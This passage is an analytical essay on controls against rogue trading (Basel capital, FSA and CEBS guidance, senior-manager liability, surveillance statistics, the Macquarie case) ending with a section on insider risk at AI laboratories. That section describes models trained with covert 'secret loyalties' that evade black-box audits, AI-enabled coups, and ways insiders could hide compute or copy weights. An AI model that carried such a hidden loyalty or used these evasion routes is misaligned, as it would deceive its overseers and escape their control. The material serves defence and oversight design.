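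The loss could still raise the base charge, because the business indicator counts operational losses among a bank's expenses. Spread over three years, EUR 4.9 billion adds at most EUR 1.63 billion a year to the example bank's indicator and about EUR 245 million to its charge.

Regulators have some justification for ignoring past losses when they set capital. One huge fraud is weak evidence that a bank will suffer another, especially once it has replaced its managers and repaired its controls. A multiplier based on recorded losses also gives banks a reason to record fewer of them. But with the multiplier fixed at 1, two banks of the same size hold the same capital against operational risk, even if only one of them confirms its trades.

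Capital absorbs a loss but doesn't help anyone find it, which is the main objection to relying on it. The formula uses recorded losses, and a rogue trader's losses aren't recorded until the bank discovers them. At the end of 2007 Kerviel's hidden trading was EUR 1.5 billion in profit, so even perfect records would have shown no loss to count. Basel II at least required banks' models to reflect their controls, however roughly, whereas the current formula takes its figures from the accounts. The committee is still refining those figures, and in March 2026 it clarified how to count rental income from investment properties (A&O Shearman, *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework*, 2026).

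Capital protects creditors and gives a bank time to close a position in an orderly way. UBS absorbed its $2.3 billion loss and still made a profit that quarter. Barings lost more than twice its capital, and no plausible capital requirement for operational risk would have covered the loss.

### The British guidance of 2008

After Société Générale announced its loss on 24 January 2008, the FSA first spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London, according to its press release. On 11 March it published issue 25 of its newsletter, Market Watch, with 17 questions and recommendations.

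The trade-press report *FSA releases systems and controls questions on SG rogue trading incident* gives that count. The table pairs some of the items with the cases they resemble. Most of the items come from *Rogue Trader Risk* (2008), an anonymous compliance blog, and the one on first-day profits comes from Mondaq's *Rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls*.

| What the FSA suggested | Earlier case |
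|---|---|
| Tell senior managers and control staff when a trader cancels or amends many trades | Kerviel's cancelled false trades |
| Analyse large profits and losses recorded on a trade's first day | Jett's immediate profits at Kidder Peabody |
| Check trades at prices away from the market | Kerviel's Solarworld pair |
| Make sure control staff understand suspense accounts and challenge their misuse | Leeson's account 88888 |
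| Get confirmations and valuations directly from outside parties | Iguchi's forged statements |
| Encourage or require two-week holidays | Iguchi's short absences |
| Check whether front-office staff are logging in to back-office computers | No close match |
| Combine several "yellow" flags about one trader into a "red" flag | Kerviel's 74 alerts |

The last suggestion was probably the most useful. Suppose a bank runs ten checks, and each wrongly flags 5% of honest traders a month. If the checks are independent, about 40% of honest traders will get at least one flag, but only about 1% will get three or more, so the bank can feasibly investigate everyone with at least three flags but not everyone with one. In practice the checks are not independent, because a busy desk with poor record-keeping will set off several at once. The bank then has to look into the record-keeping too, rather than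 get used to the flags as UBS's operations staff did.

Issue 29 followed on 30 October 2008 and reported what the FSA had learned from further talks with banks. According to Katten's *London Update* (2008), a law firm's newsletter, its subjects included trading mandates, profit attribution, confirmations, segregation of duties, computer security, and margin and cash management. Société Générale's staff had missed some of the best evidence in this last area. According to *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*, banks had themselves identified compulsory leave, computer access and cancelled or corrected trades as possible gaps.

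These newsletters were advice, and the FSA could not fine a bank merely for ignoring them. It relied instead on broad principles, such as a bank's duty to take reasonable care to run its business with adequate risk management. UBS used issue 25 in its 2008 review but later lost $2.3 billion.

An earlier fine did not prevent the control failures on Adoboli's desk at UBS. In August 2009 the FSA fined the bank £8 million because its London wealth management business had supervised employees poorly, challenged them too little and responded weakly to warning signs. The regulator expected banks to consider whether failings found in one business also existed in others. In November 2012 it reported much the same faults on Adoboli's desk.

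### The European guidelines of 2010

On 12 October 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published its *Guidelines on the management of operational risks in market-related activities*, which contain 17 principles. The list below shortens the wording in *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities* (2018), the version issued by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA.

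1. The board and senior managers know the operational risks of trading and maintain controls and reporting to match.
2. They promote a culture that reduces those risks, particularly in the front office.
3. Senior managers and control staff have the understanding, skill, authority and incentive to challenge traders.
4. Operational risk counts when the bank sets objectives and judges performance.
5. The bank acts early against fraud and suspicious activity.
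6. Traders make only the trades that their terms of reference allow.
7. The bank documents its trading properly, so that contracts are enforceable as far as possible.
8. Traders normally deal in the trading room and during trading hours.
9. Computer systems record positions, cash flows and calculations, with an audit trail.
10. The bank controls relationships between its traders and their counterparties.
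11. It designs and carries out confirmation, settlement and reconciliation properly.
12. It reconciles changes in margin with the positions on its books.
13. It identifies the sources of operational risk and monitors them closely enough.
14. It keeps the nominal value of trades and positions under strict control.
15. Its trading systems are well protected.
16. Reports warn managers of suspicious trades and serious incidents.
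17. Reports are accurate, consistent and suited to the people who receive them.

Almost every principle corresponds to a failure in an earlier case. Principle 12, for example, would have required Barings to match the cash it sent to Singapore with positions on its books. But most principles describe a result and leave the bank to choose the method, and wording such as "properly" and "closely enough" can cover a wide range of practice.

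CEBS received 13 responses to its draft of December 2009. Most supported its aims and principles, but some found the criteria and examples too detailed. In *CEBS CP 35 on the management of operational risk*, the British Bankers' Association objected that the draft dwelt too much on rogue traders, who are comparatively rare, and too little on everyday operational problems. Rogue traders are rare, as the association said, but the problems they cause often share a cause with everyday ones, since rogue traders also hide behind late bookings and unexplained breaks.

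Banks wanted to remove a requirement that control staff resolve confirmations without involving the front office, because control staff often need the trader's help. CEBS agreed to let them ask for it, provided that they remained accountable for the process. This is sensible when the trader has made an honest mistake, but it could also allow a repeat of what happened at Société Générale, where staff were accountable for checking the trades but accepted the trader's answers.

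Some respondents said that two weeks' compulsory leave might conflict with national labour law. CEBS replied that a "desk holiday", in which the employee stays at work without access to front-office systems, would also be acceptable. That would stop a trader from replacing false trades personally, but not from intercepting a colleague's questions in the office.

CEBS also said that it did not expect banks to enter fictitious deals regularly to test their controls. Respondents had warned that such deals could create operational risk. The concern is reasonable, because a forgotten fictitious deal would distort the accounts, but it does not rule out an occasional supervised test.

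Banks argued that they could not monitor each trader against limits on gross trading, because they booked and controlled gross positions by product or portfolio. CEBS removed one reference to single traders but still wanted banks to consider controls at that level, because one person usually commits the fraud. The final principle is looser than the MLex summary suggests, because it lets a bank control nominal values through limits, through schemes that replace existing contracts with new ones, or both.

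Respondents warned that penalising staff through their pay for operational losses could discourage them from reporting any. CEBS left banks to deal with this through other controls. It also did not explicitly require that risk managers have the power to reverse trades. That gap would have mattered at National Australia Bank, where it was unclear who could make the options desk reduce its risk.

The guidelines were not law, but national supervisors had until 30 June 2011 to adopt them or explain why they had not, according to *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* (2014), an announcement reposted by CEBS's successor, the European Banking Authority (EBA). That summer, Adoboli's losses in London grew out of control. In *Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities*, Sam Lee, head of operational risk in Europe at Royal Bank of Canada,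 called the guidelines a "starting point" that left national regulators room to go further.

Industry bodies have since added their own standards. *Front Office Supervision of Wholesale Traded Markets* (2025), from the standards body FMSB, advises firms on supervising their traders but leaves each firm to decide what suits its business.

### Personal liability for senior managers

A bank's shareholders pay its fines, while the managers who missed the warnings may keep their bonuses. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, was designed to change that. It has three parts:

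- Senior managers need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map showing who is responsible for what.
- The bank must certify every year that other employees who could do serious harm, including many traders, are fit for their jobs.
- Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and with due skill and care, apply to most staff.

Under the duty of responsibility, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove this. Parliament originally required managers to show that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that requirement before it took effect.

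The map addresses unclear supervision, which recurs in these cases. At Barings, two managers each thought the other supervised Leeson's daily trading. At UBS, reports went to a supervisor who had already handed over the desk. A written allocation of responsibility would have exposed these gaps, though it would not have made the supervisors competent. However, the desk heads closest to Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli might not have counted as senior managers, because the regime reserves that status for a small group near the top and covers most desk heads through certification.

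Regulators have penalised few senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's banks, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for his part in a failed computer migration at the bank. Neither case concerned unauthorised trading.

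Rogue trading has also continued under the regime. Between 2020 and 2022 a trader at the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank, recorded more than 400 false trades to hide his losses. The FCA fined the bank £13 million and banned the trader.

The earlier example of a manager deciding whether to question a profitable trader suggests how large a penalty would have to be. With a 2% chance of fraud, demanding proof cost the manager $49,000 on average and not asking cost $40,000. A penalty would make demanding proof the less costly choice only if it exceeded $450,000 and always followed a fraud the manager had missed. If regulators punish one such manager in five, it has to exceed $2.25 million. The prospect of a long investigation may also deter managers, but by this estimate small, rare fines will not change much.

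### Did accountability change behaviour?

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, and a large majority of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor this. The survey also had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime, and large trading frauds are so rare that a fall in their number over a few years wouldn't be strong evidence that the regime works.

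Critics argue that personal liability mostly produces paperwork. A manager can defend himself by showing that he took reasonable steps, so he has a strong reason to keep minutes, collect signed assurances from subordinates and record that he read each report. Keeping these records may take time away from supervision. The former supervisor at UBS left such a record by acknowledging his alerts, but the control still failed.

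Records are useful when they show how someone checked a trader's explanation, such as by calling the other party to the trade, rather than only that the trader gave one. Regulators could consider whether the records show such a check when they decide if a manager took reasonable steps. Personal liability may also discourage managers from reporting problems, since a report creates evidence that they missed the problem earlier.

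The complaint about cost has had more influence on policy. In July 2025 the British government and regulators proposed to simplify the regime, with the Treasury aiming to halve its administrative burden. The Treasury wanted to take the certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could replace them with more flexible ones. The regulators proposed giving firms more time to seek approval for someone covering a senior manager's post, and planned to settle the first changes in 2026. Temporary cover deserves some caution, because Kerviel's hidden position grew rapidly in early 2007 while his desk had no direct manager for nearly three months.

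Other jurisdictions have adopted similar rules. Hong Kong has required securities firms to name managers in charge of core functions since 2017, and Ireland introduced a senior executive regime in 2024. Australia applied an accountability regime to its largest banks in 2018 and replaced it with a broader one in 2024, under which firms must defer part of senior managers' variable pay. The United States has no equivalent general regime, but the SEC can punish managers for failing to supervise, as it did with Jett's two superiors.

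Deferred pay has an advantage over fines because the bank still holds the money when a fraud comes to light. A four-year deferral would have covered all of Adoboli's hidden trading, but not the decade or more at Daiwa. But pay may give managers too little reason to raise problems. FMSB's *Non-Financial Risk* (2026) warns that where non-financial risks count only marginally in performance reviews, banks may not consistently reinforce their expectations of staff on escalation and accountability. It adds that firms that invest mainly after incidents or regulators' findings react to risks instead of anticipating them.

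## Trade surveillance and behavioural analytics, 2008–2026

In 2008 the FSA suggested that banks combine minor warnings about a trader. Banks can do this with trade surveillance software, which searches orders and trades for signs of misconduct. Behavioural analytics adds information about the traders, such as when they log in, whether they take leave and what they write to each other.

Banks use much of their trade surveillance to protect the market from abuses such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them to mislead others. A trader who hides losses from his employer may leave no sign in market data, because fictitious trades never reach the market. The bank has to search its own records as well as exchange data to find him.

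### Warning signs and their innocent causes

| Warning sign | Data needed | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many cancelled, amended or backdated trades | Every version of each booking, with times and user names | Adding a client's details later |
| Prices away from the market | Trade prices, and each day's high and low from an outside source | A typing error |
| Large gross but small net position | All positions, including internal trades | Dealing for many customers |
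| Profit out of line with risk | Daily profit, positions and limits | Fees from a large client order |
| Work at odd hours | Login and building-entry records | Covering a market in another time zone |
| Unused leave | Personnel records | Staff shortages |
| Suspicious wording | Emails, chats and recorded calls | A joke |

A bank can use value at risk (VaR) to compare a desk's profit with its risk. Suppose a desk has a one-day 99% VaR of $1 million. Under a normal distribution, VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, so one standard deviation of the desk's daily result is about $430,000. Over 250 trading days, the standard deviation is $430,000 × √250, or about $6.8 million. A profit of $50 million for the year is therefore more than seven standard deviations above zero. The desk may have a steady income from customers, which profit attribution should reveal. If it has no such income, its true risk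 is probably much larger than the reported figure.

### How rules, statistics and language models score a trader

According to *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), most trade surveillance still relies on fixed rules and simple thresholds. A rule that flags anyone who cancels more than 50 trades a month, for example, is easy to explain, but it treats a trader who cancels 49 the same as one who cancels none.

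Statistical outlier detection measures how unusual a trader is:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the trader's figure, μ is the average for comparison and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a trader cancels 60 trades in a month. If his colleagues average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, his score is 4, which is very unusual. But if his own past average is 55 with a standard deviation of 5, his score against that is only 1. A trader who has been hiding losses for years can look normal compared with his own past, so the bank needs both comparisons.

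Researchers working with Consob, the Italian market regulator, look for insider trading by finding sudden departures from an investor's own habits and from those of similar investors. Their earlier method grouped investors by three measures of their trading, but these may leave out important details of a long trading history, according to *Dimensionality reduction techniques to support insider trading detection* (2024).

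More complex models can learn what normal behaviour looks like. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes one trained only on innocent activity, so that anything unfamiliar would stand out. The data came from CERT, a set of artificial activity logs for 1,000 employees of a fictional organisation. A real bank cannot be sure that its past records contain no misconduct. If UBS had trained such a model on its records for 2009 and 2010, the model would have learned Kweku Adoboli's false trades as normal.

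Other models learn from labelled examples of misconduct. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, gives each warning sign a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. But most banks have caught very few rogue traders, if any, so they have little to train it on.

A language model can read messages and trade records together, assess whether they match a written description of misconduct, and give reasons. This could help detect misconduct discussed in innocent wording. Adoboli and a colleague called their hidden profits the "Umbrella", a word that no list of suspicious terms would have included, but a language model might have flagged the messages because they showed two traders deciding how much profit to declare.

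### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 5 of a bank's 10,000 traders are concealing losses. A test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest traders. On average it flags 4.5 of the five, along with about 100 of the 9,995 honest traders. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is:

Precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the rate of false flags and b is the base rate, the share of traders concealing losses. In the example, precision is about 4%. The test classifies about 99% of traders correctly, but a test that flagged nobody would classify about 99.95% correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure when misconduct is rare.

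Better detection would barely help, because even if the test caught all five, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. To make half the flags correct, the bank would have to cut the rate of false flags from 1% to about 0.045%, or one honest trader in 2,200.

*Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* reports that false positives in systems for detecting money laundering often exceed 95%. If this means the share of alerts that are false, it is close to the 96% in the example. A figure this high can therefore result from the rarity of real cases, even if the test is good.

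Whether a bank can handle so many false alerts depends on how much work each one takes. If checking an alert means an hour spent calling the other party to the trade, one person can clear 105 alerts in less than three working weeks. The wages for that are tiny compared with a loss of $2 billion. But if the test runs every month and flags different honest traders each time, it produces about 1,200 false alerts a year. Staff may then start closing alerts without checking them, as they did at Société Générale and UBS.

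### Requiring more than one signal

A bank can reduce false alerts by investigating only when several tests flag the same activity. The table applies to tests that are all as accurate as the one in the example and whose errors are independent.

| When the bank investigates | Concealing traders flagged, out of 5 | Honest traders flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags the trader | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
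| Either of two tests does | 4.95 | 199 | 2% |
| Both of two tests do | 4.05 | 1 | 80% |
| At least two of three do | 4.86 | 3 | 62% |
| All three do | 3.65 | 0.01 | over 99% |

Requiring two tests to agree almost eliminates false alerts, but the share of concealing traders the bank misses rises from 10% to 19%. Requiring two out of three to agree produces fewer false alerts and misses fewer concealing traders than a single test. But in practice, an untidy desk can set off several tests at once. If 30% of the honest traders who fail one test also fail the other, requiring both produces 30 false alerts instead of one, and precision falls to 12%.

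Flynt (2026) simulated a company with three insider threats in *OrgForge-IT* to test this kind of system. The main detector escalated a case only when it found two signals within seven days. That excluded a careless employee whose only sign was a password left in code, so Flynt added a separate scan for such cases. Short time windows can also hide a slow fraud. One simulated insider copied files, compressed them and moved them out on different days, and each step alone looked minor.

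*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that combining several kinds of evidence cut false alarms on the CERT data from about 80 a day to 6. The paper calls the data real, although it is synthetic. Another method in the same test produced less than one false alarm a day but found almost none of the insiders.

### Measured results for newer systems

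*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors, including a logistic regression and language models, on 900 artificial trading records, half of which belonged to a pattern of market abuse. The logistic regression was trained on 900 other labelled records, while the language models received no examples. Recall is the share of abusive records that each detector caught.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
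|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 90% |
| Fixed rules | 72% | 80% |
| Claude Fable | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 60% |

The simplest learning method did best, partly because it had examples to learn from. But its 90% precision depends on half the records being abusive, and implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 10% of the innocent ones. At that rate, it would flag about 1,000 honest traders in the earlier example to find four or five dishonest ones.

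The language models also relied on clues that a real trader would not provide. Every model did worse when neutral account names replaced ones that hinted at a trader's role.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the models to judge 256 orders from an AI trader, half of which broke the simulation's rules. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 6% of the bad orders when given only the records, and 15% when also given the trader's explanation. Telling it to check the explanation cut this to under 2%. The effect was not clear in the other three models.

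False alarms also varied widely between models in Flynt's simulation. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both caught the two insiders in the main test and got the same final score. But in a period when nobody had done anything wrong, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 employees and Llama flagged 39. Eight of the ten models also wrongly treated an employee as a suspect when an insider had broken into that employee's account.

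A perfect detection rate can rest on very few cases. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), two language models found all four insider logs among 381 ordinary ones, though one model's false-alarm rate was slightly above 10%. A model that catches 70% of such logs would find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

Results from related fields are more encouraging but harder to apply to rogue trading. *PumpSense* (2026) tested two models on Telegram messages announcing schemes to push up the price of a cryptocurrency. One caught 88% of the announcements with 71% precision, and the other caught 78% with 89% precision. Unlike a trader hiding losses, however, the organisers of these schemes want people to read their messages.

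Banks could also use language models to sort the alerts that other systems produce. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested this on alerts about people on public sanctions lists. The models greatly reduced human reviewers' work, but they dismissed about 2% of the listed people whom a fixed rule would have sent to them. The paper therefore recommends that people review the alerts a model dismisses.

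None of these tests used a bank's own traders, so they cannot show how often such a system would catch a real rogue trader. A bank considering one should ask the seller how many real cases the system has found and how many honest people it has flagged.

### Macquarie's missed warnings, 2020–2022

Macquarie's London branch missed a fraud that a simple count could have brought to light. Between 17 June 2020 and 23 February 2022, a fairly junior metals trader recorded 426 fictitious trades to hide his losses. Closing his positions cost the bank about $57.8 million. The FCA's *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures* names him as Travis Klein. In its decision of November 2024, the FCA described how he avoided the bank's checks:

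1. Klein entered exchange trades in the bank's trading system that had never taken place, which made his losses look smaller.
2. Operations staff compared that system with data from the exchanges every day, but the comparison left out trades with a future clearing date. He kept moving the date forward.
3. Product controllers had to investigate backdated trades only if their net effect on profit exceeded $50,000. They told Klein the figure, and he entered offsetting trades to stay below it.
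4. He often told the controllers about backdated trades before they could ask, and gave them a brief or false explanation.
5. He sent 46 falsified broker quotes to the staff who valued his positions, which made them look more profitable.

Moving the dates left many records, and from June 2020 to December 2021 Klein was responsible for 9,269 of his desk's 13,311 cancelled, amended and backdated entries, or 70%. Until May 2021 the bank left exchange trades like his out of its weekly report on these entries. It then included them but automatically marked them as explained, because it assumed the daily comparison with exchange data had already covered them. Supervisors received thousands of lines of data each week and relied on a summary that never highlighted his trades.

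In July 2020 operations staff noticed that several of his trades had no match at the exchange, but nobody established why. In November 2021 at least one of them knew that he was giving trades future clearing dates.

The fraud ended because of a routine risk report. On 23 February 2022 Klein closed a trade and reopened it later that day, which caused a limit breach. Staff reported their concerns. He confessed at a meeting the next day and resigned.

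Two outside reviews had criticised Macquarie's controls against unauthorised trading before the trader started, and the bank's internal auditors found related gaps in February 2020. Macquarie set up a project to fix them but gave it too few dedicated staff. The FCA concluded that the project would probably have exposed him much earlier if the bank had run it properly.

Macquarie received a 30% discount for settling, which reduced its fine to £13 million. The regulator counted the FSA's two 2008 newsletters against the bank, so ignoring that advice could at least increase a fine. It banned Klein and would also have fined him £72,000 if he had not shown serious financial hardship, according to *FCA* (2024), a summary by the law firm CMS.

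### Traders who learn the thresholds

Klein knew the threshold was $50,000, but other traders could find one by experiment. If a trader enters backdated trades worth $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000, and product control asks only about the $80,000 trade, the threshold is probably between $40,000 and $80,000.

Gross figures would have made Klein's method harder to use. If a trader backdates one trade with a gain of $900,000 and another with a loss of $870,000, the net effect is $30,000, but the gross amount is $1.77 million.

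Random checks help too, because a trader can't avoid them by keeping each entry small. If staff had compared a random 0.5% of entries with the exchange's records, they would have had about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 426 fictitious trades (1 − 0.995⁴²⁶).

The bank then has to act on what the samples reveal. The brokerage Merrill Lynch scored groups of money-laundering alerts for risk and investigated only those with at least 20 points. By April 2020 at the latest, samples showed that some groups scoring below 20 deserved reports to the authorities. In some cases, groups below the threshold led to a report more often than groups above it. Merrill did not lower the threshold until December 2023, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026). It paid a $7.5 million penalty without admitting the findings.

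### Trades missing from surveillance

A surveillance system can only examine the data it receives. In March 2024 the OCC (2024), which supervises national banks in the United States, fined JPMorgan $250 million for failing to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues. The Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined the bank about $98.2 million for inadequate monitoring between 2014 and 2023. In May the CFTC (2024) imposed a $200 million penalty but counted $100 million of the bank's payments to the other two regulators towards it, bringing the total to about $448 million.

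JPMorgan set up some of its data feeds incorrectly, and its surveillance missed billions of order messages on one American exchange from 2014 to 2021. The bank said that most came from three algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange. It checked some feeds for completeness every quarter but not those that came directly from exchanges, because it assumed that this "golden source" needed no testing. It discovered the gaps in 2021 while adding a new exchange.

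An exchange's record is better evidence than a trader's, but the bank still has to check that it receives the whole record. It could compare the number of messages its surveillance system receives each day with the number the exchange sent. If missing records mean that a test covers only 80% of concealing traders, and it catches 90% of those, it detects 72% overall.

JPMorgan promised better surveillance in 2020, when it settled an earlier spoofing case. CFTC commissioner Johnson (2024) concluded in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* that those improvements had failed.

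### Staff privacy

Banks monitor thousands of honest people to find a few dishonest ones. Trade records contain little about a trader's private life, but unused leave and odd working hours may point to illness, a divorce or a death in the family, and messages can reveal almost anything.

Scoring the tone of messages is especially hard to justify. Flynt's simulation treats passive-aggressive messages as a sign of a disgruntled insider. In a real bank, the same test could also flag employees who have a fair complaint about their manager or are preparing to report misconduct. A careful insider can avoid the test by writing neutrally. Flynt had his malicious insider do this, and two of the ten models missed the change in tone.

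European law allows employers to monitor staff but sets limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee whose company had monitored his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The court told national judges to consider whether the employer had given notice, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A bank can tell staff what kinds of data it examines but withhold the alert thresholds, which gives notice without helping rogue traders much.

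Banks can also check trade records first and read messages only when the records look suspicious. In the earlier example, the bank would read the messages of about 105 traders instead of 10,000. It would miss any fraud that shows up only in messages, but detection overall may be only slightly worse. In the CERT test of combined evidence, adding email raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, only from 0.671 to 0.675.

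## What the record suggests for overseeing insiders at AI laboratories

Like banks, AI laboratories (the companies that build the most advanced AI models) rely on highly productive people whose work few colleagues can check. An insider there might steal a model, misuse it or secretly change how it behaves.

### What an insider could do

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the laboratory's safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that almost nothing would then stop a thief from abusing the model.

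*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes two other dangers. Insiders could use an unreleased model to launch a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, or they could sabotage the research behind later models. Some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters.

Tom Davidson and colleagues, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argued that a small group, such as a laboratory's leaders, could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and AI systems could replace those people. They also worry about secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally. In the most sophisticated form, the model would scheme for that person or organisation in any situation. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that models cannot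 yet do this.

The known insider cases at AI laboratories are much smaller. An intern allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, according to a Chinese news report cited in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. That October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

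### Separating training, records and approval

Some bank controls already appear in proposals for AI laboratories. Delaney and colleagues want laboratories to tell regulators who can use, retrain or copy their internal models, whether they log all use, and which sensitive operations need more than one person's approval.

The bank cases suggest a further rule about who keeps the logs. Nick Leeson could hide his losses at Barings because the staff who kept the records took orders from him. A laboratory could divide the work like this:

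1. The research team proposes a training run, states its purpose, data and computing budget, and carries it out.
2. An operations team outside the research department registers the run and keeps the logs. Researchers can read the logs but cannot change or delete them.
3. A separate team tests the model, using weights and training data that it gets directly from operations.
4. Someone outside the research team approves the model's release, including its release to the company's own staff.

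The third step matters most for secret loyalties, because questioning a model may not be enough to reveal one. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with narrow loyalties. In some of them, only about 3% of the training examples, or one in 32, were tainted. A reviewer who read 100 random examples would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one tainted example (1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰), but would still have to recognise it. The check also fails if the person who added the tainted examples chooses which data the reviewer sees, much as Toshihide Iguchi gave Daiwa's inspectors forged statements.

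### Matching computing time to approved runs

A laboratory could also reconcile its computing time, much as a bank reconciles cash. Suppose it has 1,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In a 30-day month they provide 1,000 × 24 × 30, or 720,000, accelerator-hours. The logs assign 690,000 hours to approved runs and show 20,000 hours of idle time:

Unexplained hours = 720,000 − 690,000 − 20,000 = 10,000

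This is 1.4% of the month's capacity, enough to run 14 chips all month or the whole cluster for ten hours. Most of it probably has an ordinary cause, such as crashed jobs or quick tests that nobody registered. But retraining a finished model on a few examples takes far less computing than building it, so even 1% can matter.

The operations team should keep the difference open until system records show which jobs used the computing time and who started them. Société Générale's staff closed differences when Jérôme Kerviel offered an explanation, and a researcher's explanation would be equally weak evidence.

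An insider could also use 10,000 hours without leaving any unexplained. The table compares an unregistered job with three ways to hide one.

| What the insider does | Approved runs | Idle | Unexplained | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts an unregistered job | 690,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | The monthly calculation |
| Records the job's hours as idle | 690,000 | 30,000 | 0 | Electricity use |
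| Charges the hours to approved runs | 700,000 | 20,000 | 0 | Each run's approved budget |
| Rents chips elsewhere in the company's name | 690,000 | 30,000 | 0 | Bills from every cloud provider |

The third method is probably the hardest to detect. If the insider spreads the hours across every approved run, each run grows by only about 1.4%, which looks like a normal overrun. Operations staff could take random samples of what the chips are running and compare them with the registered code. In the last row, the company's own chips really were idle for 30,000 hours, so its logs are correct but incomplete. Sumitomo's books were also incomplete, because they left out the trades Yasuo Hamanaka made through brokers.

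None of this would reveal stolen weights, since copying a file uses almost no accelerator time.

### Limits on access

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes, and considers most technology companies' background checks insufficient. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights against insiders and organised criminals, and expects that a laboratory could introduce them within six to 12 months.

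A limit on outgoing data works somewhat like a gross position limit. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A connection of ten gigabits a second can copy them in about 13 minutes. If no more than ten gigabytes a day can leave the system, the same copy takes 100 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit has to apply to everyone's combined transfers, because if each employee had a separate limit, ten colluding employees could finish in ten days.

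Research knowledge is harder to restrict because it is spread among many people and documents. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends sharing it only with those who need it. Protecting it from the most capable governments could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work and travel. These measures would make a laboratory a less attractive place to work, and researchers might miss useful ideas from other teams.

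Access inside an AI laboratory can become broad. Five people cited in a Reuters report, which NDTV republished, said OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately and that the repository does not contain model weights.

### Compulsory leave

The argument for sending AI researchers on compulsory leave comes from banking, where a trader who hides losses usually has to keep working to conceal them. Leave could expose a researcher who has to keep restarting an unregistered job or answering questions about it. It would do little against someone who has already copied the weights or finished training a secret loyalty into a model, because neither requires further work.

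While an employee is on leave, the laboratory would have to suspend their automated jobs and AI agents as well as their password. Otherwise the work could continue, much as John Rusnak kept trading for Allfirst while he was away. Managers would also need to plan leave around long training runs, which may depend on a few specialists.

### Unexplained successes

Kidder Peabody's managers could have discovered Joseph Jett's false profits by asking what produced them, and laboratories could ask the same about surprisingly good research results. Suppose that in earlier runs, doubling the computing power raised a test score by about three points. If a team doubles it and reports a gain of 11, the laboratory could ask what produced the other eight.

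A team that reports an unusually good test result may have found a better method. Or it may have trained the model on the test questions, used computing time that is missing from the log, or failed to notice that the model had tampered with the test. A second team could check by repeating the work from the registered code and data. Laboratory managers may be as reluctant to order this check on a star researcher as bank managers were to question a star trader.

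This control would produce more false alarms in research than in trading. A bank can estimate what a low-risk trade should earn, but nobody knows in advance how much a new idea will improve a model, and laboratories hire people to find such improvements. It would also miss thefts and secret loyalties that have no effect on test scores.

### Records that laboratories lack

A bank's trades usually involve someone outside the bank, who can contradict a false record or demand cash. Copying a model's weights may leave neither kind of evidence, because the original file stays in place and no other company expects a payment. A secret loyalty also involves no counterparty whom the laboratory could contact to check for it.

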